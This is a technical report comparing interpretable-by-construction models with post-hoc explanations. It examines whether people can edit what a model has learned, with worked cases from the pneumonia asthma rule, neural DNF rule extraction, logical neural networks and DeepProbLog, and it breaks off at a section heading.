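# Models built to be readable, explanations recovered after training, and whether experts can edit what a model has learned

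## What is being compared, and what counts as an edit

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted to past examples, that turns a description of a case into a prediction. People want to know how a model reaches its predictions, partly to decide whether to trust it and partly to fix it when it has learned something wrong. They can restrict the model from the start to a form that people can read, or train whatever predicts best and work out an explanation afterwards. Neurosymbolic models, which join neural networks to explicit rules, belong at least partly to the first group. The choice matters to anyone who wants to change what a model has learned, as a medical study from the 1990s shows.

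### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tried using machine learning to decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home, based on each patient's estimated probability of death. Neural networks did best, but the project chose logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature of the patient a single weight. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

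One of the methods being tested produced if-then rules, and on one dataset it learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that used this pattern to advise on admissions would send asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

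The team could see the bad rule and delete it. Logistic regression had learned the same thing, and they could repair it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero. Caruana and colleagues inferred from the rules that the network had "certainly" learned the pattern too, though Caruana wrote "probably" in the slides of a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017). The asthma problem alone would not have ruled the network out, because the team knew they could retrain it without asthmatic patients, drop the asthma input, or relabel the asthmatic patients as deaths. They worried about the patterns they had not found. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective because pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and nobody could inspect the network to check.

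The project gave up less accuracy than the best-known figures suggest. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Caruana and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a gap of about 0.02 on the other.

| Model | Death, 14,199 patients | Dire outcome, 2,287 patients |
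|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | no figure | 0.851 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | not tried |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | not tried |
| Additive model | 0.854 | not tried |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | not tried |
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |

The wide gap comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as death. Its logistic regression scored about 0.83 when trained on 800 or 1,200 patients and fell to 0.774 only when trained on all 1,601. The researchers thought this might have been because of how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's score. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*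 (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the larger dataset to compare eight methods by the share of predicted survivors who died, and found all the models within one percentage point of each other.

The additive models in the table are the ones Caruana and colleagues built when they returned to the larger dataset. The better of them computes a risk score for each patient:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

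Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve over one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a map over a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The score is the log-odds of death, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With 46 features and ten pairs, the whole model is 56 graphs. One of them showed asthma lowering risk. Two more showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering risk. The 1990s team had missed these two, and Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause as the asthma result. A person can repair the model by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph. The 2015 paper describes this repair but reports neither the accuracy of a repaired model nor a trial in which doctors made the change. Software that let doctors do so came later.

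### Why nobody can read reasons off the weights

The 1997 network is small enough to describe completely. It takes in 63 numbers for each patient (age, temperature, a 1 or a 0 for asthma and so on) and has eight hidden units and one output unit. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a smooth curve. The output unit does the same with the eight results to produce the estimated risk. Training compares that estimate with what happened to the patient, 0 for survival and 1 for death, and shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The researchers went through 9,847 patients 20,000 times. The trained network has about 600 weights.

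In logistic regression without interaction terms, asthma has one weight, and its sign shows whether asthma raises or lowers predicted risk for all patients. In the network, asthma has a weight into each of the eight hidden units, and each unit also mixes in the other 62 inputs. Because the curve bends, the effect of an asthma weight depends on the rest of the unit's sum. Asthma might lower the estimate for one patient and raise it for another, so no single weight gives the effect of asthma. Training rewarded only low error, so nothing pushed a hidden unit to stand for something a doctor would recognise.

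Size makes this worse. The 2005 model averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each, and large language models have billions of weights. But the problem was clear even with 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues remarked in 1997 that a trained network is hard to inspect to see what it has learned, and hard to modify to include medical knowledge missing from the training data.

### Two approaches, and a muddle over words

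An ordinary neural network, one trained only to predict well, is often called a "black box", although its owner can print every weight. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of such a model's behaviour, computed after training by a method that played no part in the training. It may be a *surrogate*, which is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate the network's outputs, or a score for how much each input mattered to a prediction. A model is *interpretable by construction* if its computation, or a stated part of it, has a form people can read. The additive pneumonia model qualifies because the heights of its graphs for a patient add up to exactly the model's prediction.

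The two differ in *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The 56 graphs match it exactly, but a post-hoc explanation may not, so someone has to measure how far off it is.

A *neurosymbolic model* combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a driving system, for example, a network might estimate the probabilities of "red light" and "pedestrian" from a camera image, while a written rule stops the car if either is present. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such models can typically count as interpretable by design, provided that the reasoning stays within bounds and that the network and the rules attach the same meanings to the symbols. A person can then trace which symbols led to the decision. This trace is faithful to the rules, but it doesn't explain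 how the network arrived at "red light", because that part of the system is still an ordinary neural network.

Authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model "interpretable" if it is constrained to a readable or otherwise useful form, and uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to account for a black box. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for connecting them to scientific knowledge, and they allow both to come either by design or after training. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, use "inherent explainability" for roughly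 what Rudin calls interpretability, and complain that the field has no agreed test for it. This report uses "interpretable by construction" and "post-hoc explanation" as defined above, and does not use "interpretable" or "explainable" alone as technical terms.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes is the best-known argument in this area. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

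1. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is a second model that approximates the first.
2. If the explanation matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. One could use the explanation instead.
3. So an explanation of a black box worth keeping is wrong somewhere.
4. If an explanation is wrong somewhere, and its users cannot tell where, they cannot rely on it, or on the black box it is supposed to vouch for.
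5. So high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by construction.

The step to 5 also requires a usable readable model to exist, and Rudin argues separately that readable models need not be less accurate. To illustrate premise 4, Rudin describes an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. The argument is still in use. In *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, Guillaud (2026) approvingly quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who argues that either the explanations are always right, in which case there was no black box, or they are sometimes wrong and deserve no trust.

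Rudin recognizes that "matched" can mean giving the same outputs as the model or reaching them in the same way, and a surrogate might do the first without the second. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate that uses race could imitate the model quite well, but it would wrongly explain that the model expects a man to be arrested because he is black, when the model never used his race. Even very high agreement in outputs is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. I think this is a more damaging point than the 90% figure, because better imitation does not fix it.

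The argument is open to attack at premise 4, because whether an explanation with errors is useful depends on its purpose. A partial explanation cannot assure someone clearing a model for use on patients that it has no hidden faults, but it can give someone a reason to reject the model, since one real fault is enough. Merry and colleagues accept that scores of input importance can expose a model that has learned from the wrong features, even though they do not show how a model behaves. In the pneumonia project, the if-then rules were enough to keep the network out of the clinic, although they were a separate model of similar patients and not an explanation of the network. Rudin concedes that many of these methods compute useful summaries of a model's predictions, but asks that people stop calling them explanations.

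For editing, though, Rudin's side has an advantage that the reply does not address. Redrawing a curve in a surrogate changes only the surrogate, and the network behaves as before until someone finds a way to transfer the change to it.

### Corrections, edits and the people who make them

A *correction* changes an intermediate value for one input without changing the model. A doctor looking at one asthmatic patient's score could replace the negative contribution from asthma with a positive one and add up the total again, but the next asthmatic patient would still get the old, low score. An *edit*, such as redrawing the asthma graph, lastingly changes the model's behaviour on a whole class of inputs. Marra and colleagues say that users of a neurosymbolic model can correct errors in a trace, and can potentially then make an edit by fine-tuning the model (training it further) so that it does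 not repeat them. The edit is much harder, and evidence that people can make corrections does not show that they can make edits.

It also matters who makes the edit. A *domain expert*, such as a doctor, knows that asthmatic patients go to intensive care but may not know any machine learning. A machine-learning engineer can relabel data and retrain a network but may see nothing odd in the asthma rule. All the network repairs that the pneumonia team considered were jobs for an engineer, but a doctor could at least specify a change to the sign of one weight, and perhaps make it. Caruana insists that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients, but this doesn't yet show that experts can.

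Five tests apply to any edit, whoever makes it. They measure control over the model, not whether the edit is right. Nobody can work out from the records how high the asthma graph should go, and hospitals cannot ethically withhold care from asthmatic patients to find out. The right answer also depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia do die less often. Here is how the asthma edit does on the five tests.

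1. *Does it take effect?* Yes. Raise the graph's value for asthma and the score of an asthmatic patient goes up by the same amount.

2. *Does it cover the cases meant?* Mostly. The hospital database recorded a condition that the notes did not mention in the same way as a condition the patient did not have, so the edit misses any asthmatic patient whose notes were silent. And an asthmatic patient with chronic lung disease still gets the unearned reduction from that other graph.

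3. *Does it leave other cases alone?* Redrawing only the value for asthma does, so long as asthma appears in none of the pair terms. Deleting the graph is slightly different. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so if asthma pulls the score down, not having asthma must push it up a little, and deletion removes that too.

4. *Can a person predict its effect beforehand?* Yes, with pencil and paper. For a patient at the average risk of about 10%, adding one point to the score gives about 23%. Retraining a network without its asthma input offers nothing comparable, because inputs that tend to accompany asthma, wheezing for instance, may take over its role. Caruana's advice is to keep the offending feature in the model.

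5. *Does it survive further training?* Here even the readable model fails. The pattern is really in the records, so a model refitted to them from scratch will learn it again, and somebody will have to repeat the edit or hold that graph fixed. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing features and retraining changes the graphs of the features that remain, so a doctor who approved all 56 would have to read them again.

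## Networks that translate into logical rules and back

Redrawing the asthma graph was easy because the additive model keeps each feature's contribution separate and then adds them up. Much of what experts know doesn't fit this form. For example, "Open the door if it is closed and right in front of you" is a rule with conditions, which a sum of separate graphs expresses badly. Some neurosymbolic models learn such rules inside a neural network. In one family of these models, software can convert the trained weights into a logic program and convert a program that a person has rewritten back into weights.

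In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained a network to steer an agent down a corridor of doors, then extracted a few logical rules from it. They rewrote the rules for a changed goal and loaded them back into the network, which then steered the agent to the new goal without retraining.

### A unit that computes "and" or "or"

The building block is a normal network unit with a restriction on its bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Cingillioglu and Russo introduced it in *pix2rule* (2021). Each input runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and values in between stand for weaker belief. The output is

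ŷ = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and an output above 0 counts as true. The bias in this network follows from the weights and from δ, a value the designer controls, whereas training can set the bias in an ordinary network to anything.

If two inputs, a and b, have weights 6 and −6, the largest absolute weight is 6 and the absolute weights sum to 12. The bias is therefore 6 − 12 = −6 when δ = 1 and +6 when δ = −1.

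| a | b | 6a − 6b | At δ = 1 | At δ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 12 | 6, true | 18, true |
| true | true | 0 | −6, false | 6, true |
| false | false | 0 | −6, false | 6, true |
| false | true | −12 | −18, false | −6, false |

At δ = 1 the unit computes "a and not b", and at δ = −1 it computes "a or not b". A positive weight includes the input in the rule as a condition, a negative weight includes its negation, and a weight of 0 leaves the input out. The value 6 matters only because tanh(6) is 0.99999, which is close enough to 1 to treat as certain.

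Values of δ between the extremes also have a logical reading. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (2026) replaces tanh with a hard switch between −1 and 1. With five inputs, all weights equal to 1 and δ = ½, the unit is true when at least four of the inputs are. At δ = 0, it takes a majority vote. People training these networks start δ at about 0.1, where a unit is close to a weighted vote, and raise it gradually to 1, because a network under strict logic from the start may fail to learn any rules.

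Neural DNF-MT has a layer of "and" units feeding a layer of "or" units. Logicians call an "or" of "ands" *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), and with enough units it can express any true-or-false function of true-or-false inputs. The 2021 design allowed two actions to be true together, but an agent has to pick one action at a time. Baugh, Dickens and Russo therefore added "mutex-tanh" (the MT), which turns the raw outputs of the "or" layer into probabilities that add up to 1.

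### From a trained network to a short program

The agents learned mostly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Baugh, Dickens and Russo could add penalties to the usual training objective to make the later translation easier. The penalties discourage "or" weights far from −6, 0 and 6, discourage "and" outputs that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and push the "or" units towards having exactly one true output at a time. The published settings for the corridor tasks give the first two penalties a coefficient of zero, leaving only the third in effect.

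Translation then takes four steps.

1. *Pruning.* Software tries removing each connection, and leaves it out if the agent's route stays the same. For a policy that acts partly at random, the test is whether any action's probability moves by more than 0.001.
2. *Thresholding.* The user picks a cut-off. Weights at least that large become 6 or −6, keeping their sign, and smaller ones become 0. A hard switch replaces tanh.
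3. *Pruning again.*
4. *Extraction.* Each "and" unit becomes a rule whose conditions are its inputs, with "not" in front of those with weight −6. Each "or" unit becomes an action that any of its rules can trigger.

From step 2 onwards, the network and the rules match exactly. If k of an "and" unit's conditions fail, its raw output is 6(1 − 2k), which is 6 when none fail and −6 or lower otherwise, so the unit is true exactly when the rule is. The same arithmetic works in reverse. A person can write a rule, assign 6, −6 or 0 to each input, and get a unit that implements it. Baugh, Dickens and Russo prove both directions, but only for the network after thresholding, which is not guaranteed to behave like the trained network. They describe the rules as a close approximation of the learned model.

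Their smallest example is a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts on square 0 and has to reach square 3, but on square 1 the controls are reversed. The extracted program has two rules, in which ":-" means "if":

`action(left) :- in_s_1.`
`action(right) :- not in_s_1.`

With these the agent arrives in three steps, the fewest possible. In a longer corridor of eleven squares, the agent starts on 7, the goal is 3, and the controls are reversed on squares 5 to 8. The extracted program amounts to "press right on squares 5, 6 and 7, and press left anywhere else". It omits square 8, which the agent never visits on the best route. A reader can work out that an agent placed on square 8 would press left and move right to 9, press left again and return to 8, and repeat this until time ran out. The reader could fix the program by adding square 8 to the rule, whereas with an ordinary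 network somebody would have had to think of testing that square to find the problem.

Some tasks need a policy that acts partly at random. When the agent in the short corridor can see only the walls beside it, squares 1 and 2 look the same, and one extracted policy goes left there with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419. For such policies, the method thresholds only the "and" layer and writes the probabilities into the program. The proof of two-way translation does not cover these programs, so it supports edits only to deterministic policies.

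### The Door Corridor edit

In the Door Corridor task the agent must turn right, open and pass through three doors, and step onto a goal square. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or "toggle", which opens a door directly in front of it. The shortest solution takes eight actions. The agent sees the 3 × 3 block of squares ahead of it, and a small image network converts this view into 16 *neural predicates*, a₀ to a₁₅, which are logical symbols that a neural network sets to true or false. The network learns what each one responds to during training, so none of them has a preset name.

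Baugh, Dickens and Russo then changed the task in two ways. In one variant the agent has to toggle the goal from the square in front of it, and in the other it has to step onto the goal and toggle there. An ordinary network trained on the original task completed neither variant within the step limit. They took the program extracted from one successful run of their own model and rewrote it once for each variant.

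| Action | Toggle the goal from in front | Toggle while standing on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | a₅ and a₈ | a₅ and a₈ and a₁₁ |
| Move forward | a₂ and not a₁ | a₂ |
| Toggle | a₃, or else a₁ and a₁₂ without a₃ | a₃, or else none of a₂, a₃ and a₁₁ |

Networks made by converting both programs back into weights finished the two variants in eight and nine actions, the minimum for each, with no further training.

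The ordinary network's failure adds little to this result. Nobody edited that network, and training a policy to walk onto the goal would not lead it to toggle the goal. A more informative comparison would have trained the ordinary network on the new goals and measured how much practice it needed to learn them. Its original training took 300,000 steps of play. The experiment does show that people can specify a change of behaviour as rules and have the edited network carry it out.

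A proof shows that edits to the model's rules take effect. The edit also covered the intended cases, but there were very few, because the corridor never varies and an agent that completes it once has met everything in the task. It is not known how the rewritten rules would behave in a corridor with a different layout.

Keeping other behaviour unchanged took more care than adding a rule. Both variants begin with the same right turn, but the two programs have different conditions for it, so at least one edit changed a rule unrelated to the new goal. This is probably because exactly one action may be true at each step. In the right-hand column, turning right requires a₁₁ and the second way of triggering a toggle requires a₁₁ to be absent, so the two cannot both be true. Anyone who adds a rule to such a program therefore has to check it against all the others.

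Prediction is where the unnamed symbols hurt. Given the truth values of a₀ to a₁₅, a person can work out the agent's next action with pencil and paper. But someone who wants the agent to toggle the goal must first find out that a₁₂, say, has something to do with the goal. The method includes a search for a definition of each symbol in terms of what is on the squares, but a later paper by an overlapping team points out that this search may find no solution. The two-way translation also excludes these symbols. An editor can recombine the sixteen that exist, but cannot write a seventeenth or repair one that responds to the wrong thing. The edit succeeded because the variants looked just like the original task to the agent, which let the authors keep the image network as it was. (Whether learned symbols mean what people take them to mean is a problem of its own, and a later section deals with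 it.)

Nobody has tested whether the edit survives further training. The paper suggests using an edited program as a "hot start" for more learning, but leaves this to future work. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of model, in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024), which trained decision trees with smooth, adjustable branches to control a building's cooling. Some trees started from a human-written rule that chills the building before electricity gets expensive. This sometimes worked, but when training took large steps or explored a lot, the trees moved away from the rule immediately and ended up no better than trees that had started from random values.

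The authors edited the model themselves, and they had also designed it, written the game and chosen the new goals. Their success is therefore very little evidence of whether a domain expert could do the same. The wider literature offers little evidence either. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning published between January 2017 and June 2025, and found that few had human subjects.

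### Where the rules and the network part company

Baugh, Dickens and Russo trained their model on the original Door Corridor task 32 times. Six of the networks could not finish the task. Of the 26 that could, 25 yielded programs that solved it in the fewest steps, and one failed during thresholding. The paper includes that network's weights, so readers can trace what went wrong.

Three "and" units feed the unit for "toggle", with weights 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. For one particular view of the corridor, their outputs are −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. The bias of an "or" unit is the sum of its weights minus the largest, here 6.38 − 4.33 = 2.05. The raw output is then

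1.29(−0.51) + 0.76(0.92) + 4.33(−0.78) + 2.05 ≈ −1.29

and tanh(−1.29) is −0.86, so "toggle" is false. "Turn right" is true, and the agent turns right. Thresholding changes the three weights to 6 and the three inputs to −1, 1 and −1. The bias becomes 12 and the raw output is −6 + 6 − 6 + 12 = 6. Now "toggle" is true, "turn right" is still true, and the program prescribes two actions at once.

The problem is the weight of 0.76. In the trained network, it was too small for the middle unit to cause a toggle against the other two. After thresholding, that unit has its own rule and can trigger a toggle alone. A higher cut-off would have deleted the 0.76, but for a policy of this kind the method uses a single cut-off for the whole network. Any value that removes the 0.76 also removes a weight of 0.56, which is the only input to another of the three units.

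Underneath this is a more general mismatch. When its inputs are all plainly true or false, the raw output of an "and" unit simplifies to

max|wᵢ| − 2F

where F is the total size of the weights on the conditions that fail. The unit remains true as long as F is less than half the largest weight. If the weights are all 6, a single failure is enough to make it false, as "and" requires. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, one of the lighter conditions can fail and the output is still 3 − 2 = 1, which counts as true. So a trained "and" unit may compute something looser than "and", and a rule that demands every condition misdescribes it. Baugh, Dickens and Russo considered a stricter bias that uses the smallest weight in place of the largest. In the same example this gives 1 − 2 = −1, correctly false, but they found the looser version easier to train.

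*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, keeps the looser unit and translates it correctly. In one example, an "and" unit has weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Half the largest weight is 3, so the unit stays true if any one of the three conditions with weights of size 2 fails, but not if two of them fail or if either condition with a weight of size 6 fails. Thresholding produces one rule with all five conditions, while the correct translation is three rules, each leaving out a different one of the conditions with weights of size 2. The method searches for every set of conditions that can fail without making the unit false, and writes a rule for each of the largest such sets. If the inputs are strictly true or false, the rules together match the unit exactly.

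The two translations were compared on ten classification datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows how much F1 drops from the trained network to the extracted rules on seven of the ten.

| Dataset | F1 lost by thresholding | F1 lost by splitting units |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Budding yeast genes | 0.159 | 0.007 |
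| Fission yeast genes | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Car evaluation | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Monk (a logic puzzle) | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Diabetes indicators | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Splitting helped on every dataset except forest cover. That was the only dataset where a neural network supplied the symbols, and the guarantee of an exact match does not hold there. The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit. The "or" layer, which was the layer that failed in the Door Corridor, is still thresholded because the outputs of trained "and" units are not strictly true or false.

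The same paper partly solves the problem of unnamed symbols. When the inputs are measurements, the network can learn a cut-off for each one during training, so that a symbol means, for example, "this measurement is above 5.2". A doctor could read such a symbol without help. On the diabetes data, there were about 28 rules, averaging two conditions each, with an F1 of 0.861. A standard decision tree scored 0.871 but had more than 31,000 branches. The rules look like a much better starting point for an expert than sixteen unnamed outputs of an image network. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues tested how well the rules matched the networks, but did not try editing them.

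Two other tasks in the original paper show how quickly extracted rules can become hard to read. In a simplified Blackjack, an ordinary network won 42.84% of games. The trained network won 42.17% when it drew its actions from its own probabilities, and the program extracted from it won 40.79%. The share of situations in which the favoured move differed from a standard table of good play rose from about a fifth to 28% after extraction. One of the extracted programs has 37 rules for combining the cards, plus 201 lines that assign probabilities to the two moves depending on which rules hold. Although the program is written in plain logic, a person would struggle to say what changing one line would do. The program takes about two seconds per game, while the network takes less than a thousandth of a second.

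In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a hotel, observing its whole situation as a single number between 0 and 499. The authors found no settings with which their model could learn this by reinforcement learning, so they trained an ordinary network first and then trained their model to imitate it. The resulting rules are therefore a surrogate for the ordinary network, a kind of explanation covered in a later section. After thresholding, the imitating models failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions. One extracted rule lists well over a hundred numbers that the situation must not match. Even an expert on taxis could do nothing with this rule, because the inputs don't describe the task in terms a driver would use.

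### Learning how much to trust ready-made rules

Other researchers avoid translation by starting with rules and learning only how much weight to give each. The older field of inductive logic programming searches for rules that fit a set of examples, but one mislabelled example can make the search go wrong. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, made the search tolerant of errors by making it gradual. Their system generates candidate rules from templates, gives each a weight, and applies them all at once to produce a degree of truth for each conclusion. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes how training then adjusts the weights as it would in a neural network. The rules are readable from the beginning, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations.

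NUDGE, a system for game-playing agents, uses an ordinary neural network to narrow down the candidate rules. In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) first train a neural agent on the game. They then search for rules, starting with very short ones and adding one condition at a time. At each round, they keep the rules whose choice of action agrees best with the neural agent's. Reinforcement learning sets the weights of the remaining rules. A typical rule is to jump when an enemy is close.

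This work includes a simpler edit than the Door Corridor one. In a game called 3Fishes, the agent controls a fish that must eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. In a variant, it must eat green fish and dodge red ones. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" in the learned rules, without any retraining. The edited agent scored 3.26, an unedited neural agent −0.37 and random play −0.64. As with Door Corridor, the researchers made the edit themselves, and the neural agent had no chance to adapt. But here anyone who had read the rules could have proposed the change, because people had named the symbols and supplied the means of detecting them. The edit was possible only because someone had provided "same colour" in advance. The researchers list the automatic discovery of such symbols as future work.

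Readers of such a policy also need to look at the weights. In a game about opening chests with matching keys, setting every weight in the trained agents' rules to 1 cut the average score from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. The wording of the rules did not change, so an expert who approved them without seeing the weights would have approved both agents.

Newer systems try to do without the templates. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) use attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each input, to choose which conditions go into a rule. They report that the system recovers the correct rules even when a moderate share of the training labels is wrong. This makes it more likely that there will be a sound rule to edit, but it doesn't show that people can edit it.

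Logical Neural Networks, from a team at IBM, go furthest in removing the gap between network and rules. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, give every "and", "or", "not" and named statement in a set of formulas a neuron of its own, so that the formulas are the network and there is nothing to convert. Truth runs from 0 to 1, and an "and" neuron computes

f(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

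where the simplest choice of f cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With β = 1 and two inputs of weight 1, one false input brings the result down to 0, as in ordinary logic. An input with weight 0 has no effect. An input with weight ½ that turns out false leaves the result at ½, and at that point the word "and" on the neuron no longer tells a reader quite what it computes. Each neuron also keeps a lower and an upper bound on its truth, which allows it to register "unknown" when the bounds are far apart and "contradiction" when they cross.

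Graf and Emami tried these networks on toy problems in heating and cooling. They began with templates that contained a decoy, such as "if it is hot and [something irrelevant], turn on the air conditioning", and training reduced the decoy's weight to 0. The weights nearly always settled at 0 or 1, leaving a rule in plain logic. Graf and Emami point out that they had designed the problems so that the best answer was a plain rule. They also tested the smooth decision trees on a more realistic simulation and found that crisper decisions made the trees easier to read but harder to train. Overall, a three-line rule they wrote by hand beat all the learned controllers in that simulation. It did badly in cool months because it ran the cooling unnecessarily, but they note that a person could fix this by adding another rule.

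The reliance on templates is still the weak point. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) used the same kind of neuron to learn rules, but somebody had to supply their general form. *Neural Reasoning Networks*, by Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, lets the structure change during training by dropping connections and proposing new ones based on which features have proved useful. On 22 tabular datasets, its networks ranked cases about as well as random forests and boosted trees, and each prediction comes with the conditions that produced it.

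In the IBM design, a user can insert a formula into the network and choose which neurons training is allowed to change. This may be the design's most useful feature for editing, though its authors mention it only in passing. In principle, an expert could add a rule and hold it fixed while the rest of the model went on learning, a protection the asthma edit lacked. Riegel and colleagues do not report an experiment in which someone adds a rule, resumes training and checks that the behaviour is still there.

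## Neural recognition feeding explicit reasoning, and correcting its concepts

The Door Corridor agent was hard to edit because its symbols were learned in training, and nobody knew beforehand what they would mean. In another design, people name the symbols, and often write the rules, before training starts. A neural network then only has to learn to recognise the symbols, and a program reasons over them. An expert who disagrees with the result can object to a particular symbol, such as "bone spur", or to a rule.

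### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*. The system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Apart from a line that declares the network, the program is a single rule:

`addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.`

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z is N1 + N2. Here `digit` is a neural predicate. For each image the network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, and the program uses them as the probabilities of statements such as "X shows a 3". The probability of a sum is the total over all the pairs of digits that produce it:

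P(sum = z) = Σᵢ P(X shows i) × P(Y shows z − i)

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the work, calculates the probability that the digits in two images sum to 1. The network assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 make 1, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

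The training examples state only the sum, never the separate digits. If the correct sum is 1, training tries to raise that 0.50 by reducing the loss L = −log P. The error signal has to pass back through the program to reach a weight θ in the network, and the chain rule of calculus splits the journey into stages:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

where pᵢ is the network's probability for digit i. The first factor is −1/0.50 = −2. The program supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ. Raising the first image's probability of being a 0 raises P by 0.6 times as much, since a 0 gives the right sum whenever the second image is a 1. For the first image being a 1, the figure is 0.2. The last factor is the usual calculation for training a neural network.

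The ten probabilities must add up to 1, which makes the combined effect easy to state. The pair 0 + 1 accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, so if the sum really is 1, the first image is a 0 with probability 0.96. Training pushes the network's 0.8 towards 0.96, its 0.1 for the digit 1 towards 0.04, and the other eight digits towards 0. One label for the sum therefore works almost like a label for each image. (The second image contributes a similar push to the same weights, because one network reads both.)

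With 30,000 training pairs, the system got 97.2% of sums right, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network that went straight from the two images to the sum. With 300 pairs, the system got 67.2% right, though this varied widely between runs, and the ordinary network got 23.6%. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute the difference to their network having only ten digits to recognise, while the ordinary one must handle a hundred combinations.

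They also changed the program to add two-digit numbers, but kept the network they had trained on single digits. Without further training, the system got 93.4% right, while an ordinary network trained on 15,000 examples of the new task got 60.9%. As with the Door Corridor edit, the system's designers made this change, and the new task used only symbols the network already supplied. In another test, they replaced 80% of the training sums with random numbers. Accuracy fell to 46.4%, but it was 73.2% when they added to the program the possibility that a label is random. So people can also write what they know about faults in their data into the program.

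As in the earlier driving example, only the steps from the symbols onward are readable. Anyone can redo the multiplication from the network's probabilities and get exactly the system's answer, but the 0.8 itself comes from an ordinary network with about 44,000 weights. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the neural and reasoning sides as black boxes to each other. A correct sum also does not prove that the symbol for "3" means 3, a problem the next section discusses.

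### A layer of named concepts

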